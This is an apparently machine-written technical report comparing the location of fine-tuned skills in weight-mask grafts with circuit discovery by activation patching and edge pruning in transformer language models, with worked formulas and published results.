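# Weight-Mask Skill Localization Compared with Activation-Based Circuit Discovery

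## Background: skills, weights, activations and circuits

Skill localization is the search for the parts of a neural network that hold its ability to do a particular task. In language models, the search usually starts from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a general-purpose pretrained model further on examples of one task or one kind of material. Researchers then try to locate the ability that the model has gained or greatly improved. Some look in the weights, the numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Others look in the activations, the numbers that the model computes afresh each time it processes a text. The two approaches share many techniques, but their answers may not be interchangeable.

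### The transformer as a running sum

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to what it received. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total, the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, the residual stream. A layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by some of the layer's weights to get its input. It "writes to" the stream when it adds its output back in, after another multiplication.

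Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together, so researchers can treat each head as a separate unit. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately using many neurons, and each neuron also adds its own vector to the stream. In the rest of this report, "component" means an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

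Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of layer i as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1))

where y_0 is the embedding and f_i is whatever computation the layer performs. Every earlier output enters the sum as a separate term. That is what gives meaning to an edge, the connection by which one component's output enters a later component's input. A researcher can change the term y_3 in the input of layer 7 and leave it alone in the input of layer 8. Splitting the layers into heads gives many more edges, and their number grows roughly with the square of the number of components: Bhaskar and colleagues put it at 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion weights.

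A circuit is a small set of components and edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is ablated, or overwritten with uninformative values. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name into the output.

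### Weights, activations and the two questions

An attention head's output is an activation that depends on the head's own weight matrices and on the residual stream that reaches it, which in turn depends on the text and the weights of every earlier component. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) explained that they searched the weights because activations vary with the input and with a large set of parameters, and they wanted to pin the skill for a whole task to specific parameters.

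Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture as it was, so each weight in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the pretrained one. Writing θ_pre and θ_ft for the two sets of values, the weight change is

Δθ = θ_ft − θ_pre.

A skill is the ability to do one task, measured by how much better the fine-tuned model performs than the pretrained model. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested models on a task that lists objects in boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q …") and asks what one of the boxes contains. The pretrained model Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly. Goat-7B, the same model after fine-tuning on arithmetic, answered 82% correctly. The skill here is the 16-point gain, which came without direct training on the task.

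One question is which of the changed weights carry the skill. In the box example, these are the Goat weight values that would have to be copied into Llama, with all its other weights left as they were, to bring it up to 82%. This copying is called grafting. Another question is which components and edges produce the behaviour on a given input, for instance which heads lead a model from "Box F contains the" to "apple". The first question requires two models with different weights, whereas the second can be asked about a single model, including Llama before fine-tuning. A head can belong to the circuit for a skill even if fine-tuning did not change its weights.

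### Training a mask

Both searches often take the form of a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which items to keep. For each item the researcher uses the value

z · (kept value) + (1 − z) · (replacement value)

with z equal to one or zero. In grafting the items are weights, the kept value is the fine-tuned one and the replacement is the pretrained one. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, masked the weights of a single model and replaced the discarded ones with zero. Bhaskar and colleagues masked edges, and replaced the activation that travels along a discarded edge with the activation from a slightly altered input. One z can also govern a whole group of weights, such as all those belonging to a neuron.

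With n items there are 2ⁿ possible masks, far too many to try. Gradient descent, the usual way to set millions of numbers, repeatedly adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers an error score, but a switch with only two positions has no slope to follow. The simplest remedy is to give each item a real number S and replace the switch with the sigmoid, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), which rises smoothly from 0.018 at S = −4 through 0.5 at S = 0 to 0.982 at S = 4. Panigrahi and colleagues trained their grafting masks this way. But a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero or one, so every weight is a blend of two values during training, and rounding at the end can yield a model that was never tested in training.

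Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, designed the hard concrete distribution to get round this. At every training step it draws each mask value at random, as follows:

u ~ Uniform(0, 1)

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The number log α is the only one that the search learns, one per mask entry. The temperature β, between zero and one, pushes s towards the ends of its range. The constants are usually γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, so the third line stretches the interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from −0.1 to 1.1, and the fourth line cuts off whatever sticks out. Any s below 1/12 gives a mask value of exactly zero, and any s above 11/12 gives exactly one. With log α = 0 and β = 0.5, about 23% of draws are exact zeros, 23% are exact ones, and the rest fall in between. Raising log α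 to 3 makes 86% of the draws exact ones and fewer than 2% zeros. The randomness has a purpose beyond variety. The cut-off in the last line is flat outside the interval, where gradient descent would stall, but averaged over many draws it behaves like a smooth curve. (Bhaskar and colleagues put log α outside the division by β, which only changes the scale of the learned number.)

Left to itself this search would have little reason to discard anything, since keeping every item gives back the complete model. So the error score gets a second term, a sparsity penalty that charges for each item in proportion to the probability that its mask value is not zero:

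P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)).

For log α = 0 and β = 0.5, this probability is 0.77, which matches the 23% of exact zeros above. The full objective is the average task loss plus λ times the average of these probabilities. The researcher's choice of λ sets the trade-off between task performance and mask size, and so partly determines how large the resulting mask is. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant.

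Louizos and colleagues trained the network's weights together with the mask to make the network smaller. For localization, the weights must stay frozen, because otherwise the search could teach the model the task instead of locating an ability it already has. After training, the researcher drops the random draw, computes one value per item from log α, and rounds it to one (keep) or zero (remove) using a threshold such as 0.5. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, follow the same procedure and round when they apply the mask. Performance has to be measured again after rounding, since an entry that was 0.55 is now one.

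### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

Once a method has selected some weights or components, three tests apply to the selection.

A selection is sufficient if it alone restores the behaviour. Sufficiency is relative to what is already in place. If fresh batteries make a dead torch light, they were sufficient to restore it, but only because the bulb already worked. Similarly, a few grafted weights that restore a skill do so in combination with all the pretrained weights around them.

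A selection is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. This test can miss components that contribute to the behaviour if others can replace them. A hall with two lamps stays lit when either one fails, so neither lamp is necessary, though both give light. Transformers have similar backups. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name only when the heads that normally do it are disabled.

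Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit's output matches that of the full model. A faithful circuit therefore reproduces the model's mistakes too. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), a circuit is faithful if ablating all edges outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged.

Researchers turn this into a number in more than one way. Prakash and colleagues divide the circuit's accuracy by the model's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, first subtract the score m(∅) of a model with every component ablated:

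faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(model) − m(∅)).

If the ablated model scores 1, the circuit 4 and the full model 5, the plain ratio is 4/5 = 0.8 and the corrected one is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues also point out that "faithfulness" is used for two aims, finding the parts that help performance and finding every part that affects it, including those that hurt it. GPT-2 small, for example, has attention heads that lower the score of the correct name, and a circuit that omits them can score above 1. That is a good result under the first aim but an error under the second.

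Results also depend on the value that replaces an ablated activation. Wang and colleagues used average activations rather than the more obvious choice of zeros. They considered zero arbitrary, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and found that it gave noisy results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested published circuits under several ablation choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges. They found faithfulness scores highly sensitive to these choices, so a score means little unless the ablation method is also reported.

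### Activation patching, within one model and across two

Activation patching, the basic experiment on activations, replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. In the ordinary, within-model form, both runs use the same model on different inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the clean input "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and the corrupted input "The Louvre is in", a near copy that calls for "Paris". The researcher saves the model's activations on the clean input, then runs the model on the corrupted input and overwrites one chosen component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation was sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call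 this denoising. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the right answer breaks, which tests whether the activation is necessary.

The choice of input pair determines which components the experiment can detect. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre identifies the components that handle the landmark. Changing the prompt from English to Italian while keeping the same building identifies the components that handle the language, but mostly misses those that recall the city.

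Denoising and noising can identify different components of the same circuit. Suppose component C produces the right output only if A and B both deliver the right signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still wrong, so denoising one component at a time misses both. Noising either one breaks the output, so noising finds both. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising finds A and B, but noising misses them because the other component still delivers the right signal.

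Another of their examples, more relevant to a comparison with weights, is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the word embeddings are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already includes the result of the head's copying. In general, a patched activation includes the effects of everything upstream of it.

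Cross-model activation patching keeps the input fixed and changes the model. The method, which Prakash and colleagues introduced under that name, saves a component's activation while the fine-tuned model runs on a text, then inserts it at the same component while the pretrained model runs on the same text. Since the two runs differ only in their weights, any improvement must come from fine-tuning. But it may not come from the patched component's own weights, because the activation also reflects every weight change in earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this distinction and copies the component's weights instead.

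Cross-model patches can also copy only part of an activation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying 16 directions of the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained activations at one layer recovered roughly 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. But a pretrained model patched with another model's activations is a hybrid that no training run produced, and it can behave unlike either original model. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a case in which patching moved the pretrained model's score to −0.48, far beyond the −0.04 of the fine-tuned model that supplied the activations. That study patched in both directions between the two models, which is a sensible precaution because an effect that appears in only one direction may come from the hybrid.

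## Finding the fine-tuned weights that carry a skill

The term "skill localization" comes from Panigrahi and colleagues, who asked how few fine-tuned weights a pretrained model needs to do a new task. They tested this by grafting, which copies selected fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model, and found that a few thousand weights are enough for some fine-tuned models. Later work found that the number depends heavily on how the model was trained.

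### Building a graft

For a mask γ with one entry per weight, the grafted model is

θ(γ) = θ_pre + γ ⊙ Δθ

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The ideal search would find the mask with the lowest task loss among all masks that have at most s ones.

Panigrahi and colleagues replaced this impossible search with a sigmoid mask, built on top of a starting mask γ_base:

γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

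σ(S) measures how far the search has flipped an entry from its starting value. S starts low enough that σ(S) is close to zero, so γ begins close to γ_base. For this starting mask, they took the 0.001% of weights that fine-tuning had changed most, or about 850 weights in their main model. They then ran only 100 steps of gradient descent on S, without a sparsity penalty because so short a search can flip only a few entries.

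The chain rule shows what the search rewards. For a weight w outside the starting mask,

∂L/∂S = (∂L/∂w) · Δθ · σ(S)(1 − σ(S))

The product of the first two factors estimates how much the loss L would change if that weight moved to its fine-tuned value. So the search favours weights whose changes help on the task, given the changes already in the graft, and does not favour a weight just because it changed a lot. The last factor is almost zero at the start, which is probably why the researchers used a learning rate of ten million.

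### What fewer than 8,500 weights kept

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that fills in blanks in text instead of writing the next word. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 13 classification tasks, including sentiment, topic, paraphrase, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had a version with 64 training examples per class, and most also had one with 4,096. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and kept the embeddings frozen. About 85 million weights could change, and the grafts used at most 0.01% of them.

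The table gives their results for four tasks in the 4,096-example setting. The model must decide whether a film review is positive (SST-2), what topic a news item covers (AG News), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). Scores are accuracy in percent, except for QQP, where they are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Learned graft | Random graft of the same size | Grafted weights retrained alone | Only biases trained |
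|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 78.1 | 79.4 |

With 4,096 examples per class, every learned graft kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score. With 64, three tasks fell slightly short, at 93 to 94%. But these percentages make the method look better than it is, because the pretrained model already scores well above zero. A stricter measure counts only the gain from fine-tuning, using the random graft's score as a stand-in for the pretrained model's. By that measure, the learned grafts still kept all of the gain on SST-2, 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP, despite containing so few weights.

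The grafted and fine-tuned models did not always agree, however, giving the same label for 88.9% of test examples on QNLI and 95.3% on SST-2. QNLI has two labels, so exactly one model is right whenever they differ. Their accuracies therefore imply that only the fine-tuned model was right on about 7% of the QNLI test examples, and only the grafted model on about 4%.

The graft was also better calibrated than the fine-tuned model. Panigrahi and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It fell from 10.2 points in the fine-tuned model to 1.0 in the graft on QNLI, and from 7.4 to 3.1 on SST-2. The graft also did better on unfamiliar data. When trained on QNLI and tested on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs without questions, it scored 80.1% against the fine-tuned model's 62.1%. The changes to the other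 99.99% of the weights therefore did matter, because they added little accuracy on the task but made the model overconfident and less accurate on unfamiliar data.

The method also worked outside this setting, but less neatly. Grafts needed 0.03% of the weights with up to 50,000 examples per class. GPT-2 small, which predicts the next word, needed 0.05%, or up to 42,500 weights, to get from 81.9% to within about two points on QNLI.

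### Controls

A claim that a particular set of weights carries a skill needs a comparison with other sets of the same size. Grafting randomly chosen weights fails badly, as the table shows, and accuracy on QNLI was still at chance (50.7%) when the random graft was made a hundred times larger, at 1% of the weights. Grafting the weights that moved most during fine-tuning did much worse than the learned mask when the masks were small, although the two sets share many weights. So the distance a weight moved is only a poor guide to its importance.

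Another comparison used a mask from FISH, an older method that picks the weights that most affect the pretrained model's output. This mask reached only 65.1% on QNLI. On SST-2 it reached 90.8%, about nine-tenths of the gain, although its overlap with the learned mask (shared weights divided by all weights in either mask) was only 9.2%. So quite different sets of weights can restore much the same skill.

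Biases are the constants that a layer adds to its output, and they make up about 0.1% of the weights. Training only the biases works well, as the last column shows, but grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model works poorly. The weights that could learn a task are therefore not necessarily those that did learn it, and a localization study has to distinguish between them.

Panigrahi and colleagues also reset the model to its pretrained values and trained only the weights in the learned region. The retrained model scored 87.4% on QNLI, compared with 84.7% for the graft, so the region is a good place to learn that task. On SNLI, however, it scored only 66.4%, compared with 80.1% for the graft, so retraining these weights did not reproduce what they had learned during full fine-tuning.

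Finally, they tried setting the weights outside the region to zero instead of to their pretrained values. Even a region containing 90% of all weights then showed no skill, so the grafts depend on the pretrained weights around them.

The best evidence that the masks are task-specific comes from a model fine-tuned on eight datasets at once. The researchers searched for a separate mask for each task, and the masks overlapped little, though slightly more for similar tasks. Grafting one task's mask helped that task and a few related ones. Grafting the union of several tasks' masks recovered around 70% of the gain on those tasks and mostly did not improve unrelated ones. The mask for MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, helped with QQP, but the QQP mask did not help with MRPC.

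### Where the selected weights sit

For most tasks, though not AG News, the selected weights cluster in the middle layers. They are mainly in the value matrices of attention heads, which determine what information a head passes on; the first matrix of each MLP layer, which reads from the residual stream; and LayerNorm, which rescales the vectors that pass between layers. The selected LayerNorm weights are spread evenly across all depths.

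This is suggestive, but it falls far short of identifying a circuit. A value matrix belongs to one head, whereas a LayerNorm weight affects every head or neuron that uses the rescaled vector, and circuit diagrams usually have no node for it. A list of weights also doesn't show which components exchange information. Weight patching copies over all of a component's weights together, which is less precise but gives a unit that activation methods can also test.

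### Sufficiency without necessity

All of these tests add fine-tuned weights to a pretrained model, so they test sufficiency. A test of necessity would go the other way: start from the fine-tuned model and reset only the selected weights,

θ_ft − γ ⊙ Δθ

and see whether the skill disappears. Panigrahi and colleagues did not report this experiment. If the effects of the weight changes simply added up, it would be redundant, since a region that supplied 91% of the gain would take 91% away when removed. In a network with backups they need not add up. The remaining changes might be enough to do most of the task by themselves, in which case the region would be one sufficient place among several. The SST-2 result with the FISH mask makes this a live possibility.

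### Does sparsity belong to the skill or to the training?

For anyone applying the method, the most important result is that its success depends on the optimizer. Panigrahi and colleagues repeated the search on models they had fine-tuned with AdamW, a variant of Adam that is standard for language models. On both SST-2 and QNLI, small grafts from these models performed far worse than grafts from SGD-trained ones, although the two optimizers produce similar accuracy when the embeddings stay frozen.

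The likely reason is how Adam sets its steps. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with little effect on the loss barely move. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels most of that difference. According to the analysis of Adam in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), the typical step is close to the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. Thousands of such steps spread small changes over the whole model, and the task may come to depend on many of them together.

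Panigrahi and colleagues recovered sparse grafts by adding a penalty to the AdamW training loss, equal to 0.001 times the sum of |θ_ft − θ_pre| over all weights. This L1 penalty pulls every changed weight towards its pretrained value with the same force, however small the change, so a change survives only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty. The one exception was a model trained with AdamW on eight tasks together, which had sparse task masks without any penalty. The researchers speculated that having to do several tasks at once encourages a model to separate them.

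The sparsity of a skill's graft therefore depends on how the model was fine-tuned. With the same task and architecture and roughly the same accuracy, the grafts still differed according to the optimizer and the penalty. A claim such as "this skill sits in 8,500 weights" applies only to one fine-tuned model. It also depends on the search, which took only 100 steps from the weights that had moved most. Under AdamW, movement is a poorer guide to importance, so the search could have missed a sparse graft.

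### When a random tenth is enough

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how many of its fine-tuning weight changes a model can lose, without trying to locate the skill. Their procedure, DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drops each weight change at random with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a random tenth of the changes remains, each ten times its original size. This preserved most of the skill in models from RoBERTa-base to fine-tuned versions of Llama. For WizardMath-70B, a 70-billion-weight model fine-tuned on mathematics, keeping just 1% of the changes was enough.

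The rescaling is essential. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, and fine-tuning changes its total by the sum of c_1, …, c_n, where c_j is a weight change times its input. Random dropping with rescaling leaves the expected sum intact, and the variance of the result is

(p / (1 − p)) · (c_1² + … + c_n²)

If all the c_j are equal, the typical error as a share of the sum is √(p / ((1 − p)n)). With 768 inputs, the width of RoBERTa-base, that is 11% for p = 0.9 and 36% for p = 0.99. Real contributions vary in sign and size, which makes the error larger, but the formula shows why wide models tolerate more dropping: the error shrinks as n grows.

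It also fits the failures. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, dropped 99% of the weight changes in BERT, a model of similar size and age to RoBERTa, and accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.25% to 51.00%. When they penalized the squared size of the changes during Adam training, accuracy after the same dropping was 88.17%. As in the L1 result above, restraining movement during training made the changes easier to thin out afterwards. But the type of penalty and the way of choosing which changes to keep matter. With an L1 penalty, keeping the largest 1% of changes gave 83.14% on SST-2 but only 12.30 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement on which the unpruned model scored 56.24.

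If a random tenth of the fine-tuning changes restores a skill, as in DARE, then a carefully chosen tenth that also restores it doesn't show where the skill is located. This objection doesn't apply to the 0.01% grafts, because random sets of that size fail to restore the skill. DARE also differs from grafting because it multiplies the changes it keeps by ten, so those weights no longer have their fine-tuned values.

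Random dropping also gives indirect evidence about whether any region is necessary for a skill. At p = 0.9, it removes about nine-tenths of the weight changes in any region chosen in advance, and the skill survives. In those models, at least, no small region of changes seems indispensable once the remaining changes are scaled up to compensate. Removing the pretrained weights as well does far more damage. When Yu and colleagues set a random 10% of WizardMath-13B's weights to zero, rather than 10% of its weight changes, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 64.22% to 0.38%.

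### Sparse updates in large models

More recently, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many weights fine-tuning changes in large decoder-only models, which write text by predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well or that people prefer, left 68.5 to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

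This sparsity differs in kind from Panigrahi's. A 7-billion-weight model with 77% of its weights unchanged still has 1.6 billion changed weights. Grafting all of them would reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly, so the count is only an upper limit on the size of a sufficient graft. The changes were spread almost evenly over the layers, and each matrix of changes had nearly full rank, so it could not be compressed into a few directions. LayerNorm weights, prominent in the RoBERTa grafts, hardly changed.

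Mukherjee and colleagues then reset the model and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. This matched or slightly beat full training, scoring 72.2% against 69.8% on the MATH500 mathematics test in one case. They did not train a random set of the same size for comparison, and the success of bias-only training suggests that many sets of weights might work. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead used a mask on activations to choose attention heads and neurons, then trained only the weights of those components. It trained as few as 1.59% of the model's weights and improved scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 11.4 points.

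Measured sparsity depends partly on the test for whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, and for one model the unchanged share fell from 96% to 72% under a much stricter threshold. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that scales with the size of the weight, and found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. It measured 53.8% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 77.36% for the same released model using the fixed threshold. Both tests show the gap between the two kinds of training, but individual percentages cannot be compared directly between papers.

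Number formats explain much of the rest. Most developers run and store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004. A typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003, so the weight needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the same training in the more precise float32 format gave identical performance and no sparsity. Zhu and colleagues found that the sparsity largely disappeared at higher learning rates.

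Mukherjee and colleagues had pointed to the training data instead. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, because text that the model already finds likely produces small updates, and rounding hides small updates. If so, a weight in a released model may be unchanged only because its updates were too small to survive rounding, which is little evidence about whether the skill needs it.

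Rounding does not fully explain which weights visibly change, since their positions are not random. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrices, on average 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows and columns, which the researchers attribute to the structure of the pretrained model.

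Yet Wu and colleagues compared pairs of independently trained models and found that their weight changes were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer, so the direction of one run's changes gave almost no information about the other's. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns which weights changed rather than the signs and sizes of the changes. Two runs can alter many of the same weights in unrelated ways. Wu and colleagues conclude that independent runs strengthen different circuits for the same task, but they did not trace a circuit in either model. Different weight changes can also produce the same computation, and telling these cases apart requires looking at what the components do when the model runs.

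## Finding circuits by patching activations and pruning edges

Activation patching tests one component or edge at a time, but finding a circuit requires testing all of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,467 edges in Pythia-160M and 80,581 in Pythia-1.4B, two small models built for research, even with each attention head and MLP layer treated as a single node. Automatic methods trade off accuracy against the number of model runs. They all keep the weights frozen and use pairs of clean and corrupted inputs.

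### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. It starts from the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge it swaps in the activation from the corrupted input, runs the model, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The comparison usually uses the KL divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) · log(P(token) / Q(token))

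which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as Q gives too little probability to tokens that P favours. Let C be the edges still in place. ACDC removes edge e for good if

D(p_model ‖ p_(C without e)) − D(p_model ‖ p_C) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, but the small losses add up. With τ = 0.00025, Bayat Makou and colleagues cut Pythia-410M to 4.3% of its edges and ended with a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold.

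The weakness of this greedy search is that each decision depends on the earlier ones. If two edges carry the same signal and either would be enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because that edge looks unimportant while the other remains. It then keeps the other, which has become necessary.

The search is also slow because every edge needs its own forward pass. Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC on GPT-2 small with one Nvidia H100 GPU. It took 5.2 hours with 200 examples and 11.3 hours with 400, which makes it impractical for a model the size of CodeLlama-13B.

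One remedy is to shrink the search before patching. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) did this in *APP* for path patching, a related method that traces effects along routes between heads. They scored each head by the size of its weights times the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, and discarded heads that scored low on both this measure and an older one that uses only clean activations. This removed 56% of the search space on average and cut the running time by 60 to 93%. The scores could not replace patching, however, because a head can have large weights and strong activations without doing anything specific to the task. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 small, matching the performance of the path-patching circuit took 87 heads chosen by the older score or 38 chosen by the new one, and the path-patching circuit itself had fewer than 38.

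### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in 2023, replaces the separate runs with a single gradient calculation. Let M be the quantity of interest, such as the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Cutting the edge from component u to component v adds

δ_u = (u's corrupted output) − (u's clean output)

to the input of v and leaves every other component's input alone. If δ_u is small, then

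change in M ≈ δ_u · ∂M/∂(input of v)

One forward pass on each input gives all the δ_u, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. EAP therefore scores every edge in about three passes, then keeps the edges with the highest scores.

In the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, EAP took 21 seconds on 200 examples, while ACDC took 5.2 hours. With 96.6% of edges removed, the KL divergence from the full model was 3.47 for EAP and 0.92 for ACDC, both worse than the 0.69 that a random choice between the two names in the sentence would give.

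Much of the error comes from using the slope at a single point. For example, if the score is σ(a) and corruption moves a from 6 to −2, the score falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. But the sigmoid's slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.0025 × 8 = 0.02. An important component can therefore look irrelevant because the clean input puts the network in a region where the score is nearly flat.

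EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients that Hanna and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the clean and corrupted inputs:

score = δ_u · (average of ∂M/∂(input of v) over m points on the line)

In the toy case, the slopes at a = 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.111, which gives an estimate of 0.89. Averaging takes m backward passes instead of one, but these still cover all edges together.

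Both versions score each edge with all the others in place, then rank the edges independently. The top-ranked edges may therefore include some that are disconnected because the edges that should feed them fell just below the cutoff. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw the effect on a copying task, where EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as the ACDC circuits were right 15% of the time in Pythia-160M and 2% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 92% and 88% for ACDC. In models of that size, EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover about half of the model's accuracy.

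### Learning a mask over all the edges

Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, evaluates the edges together by training a mask with one entry per edge. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a similar mask for weights, but here the replacement value is a corrupted activation instead of a pretrained weight.

Let z_ji be the mask entry for the edge from component j to component i, y_j the output of j inside the pruned network, and ỹ_j its output when the full model runs on the corrupted input. Component i then computes

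y_i = f_i( Σ_(j<i) [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ] )

where j = 0 stands for the embedding. Since y_j comes from the pruned network, the gradient for each edge takes account of which other edges are already missing. EAP has no equivalent of this.

An ordinary transformer cannot compute this equation because it adds every output into one residual stream, so two components that read the stream at the same point get the same sum. Edge Pruning instead keeps a separated stream, which is a list of all earlier outputs. Each component forms its own sum from this list using its own mask entries. When every entry is one, the network behaves exactly like the original. The method's main drawback is that the list takes up a lot of GPU memory.

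The mask entries follow the hard concrete distribution. Each edge has an entry, and so does each component. An edge survives only if its own entry and its source component's entry are both one. Removing enough edges was difficult with edge entries alone, but setting a source component's entry to zero removes all its outgoing edges at once.

The loss is

L = D(p_model ‖ p_circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

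where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target. For GPT-2 small, the target rises steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the loss while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the pressure to remove edges builds for as long as s lags behind t. Because runs settle slightly below the target, the researchers set t as high as 1.1, which no circuit can reach. The divergence term compares the circuit with the model and ignores the correct answers, so a circuit gains nothing by fixing the model's mistakes.

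At the end, the method rounds the masks, using a threshold that makes the share of ones equal the average mask value. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

### What Edge Pruning found

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on four tasks in GPT-2 small. Two were versions of indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task), one with a single sentence template and the other with 30. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year, and in the last task it picks "he" or "she" to match a name. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test data, whereas earlier studies had scored circuits on the same examples they used to find them.

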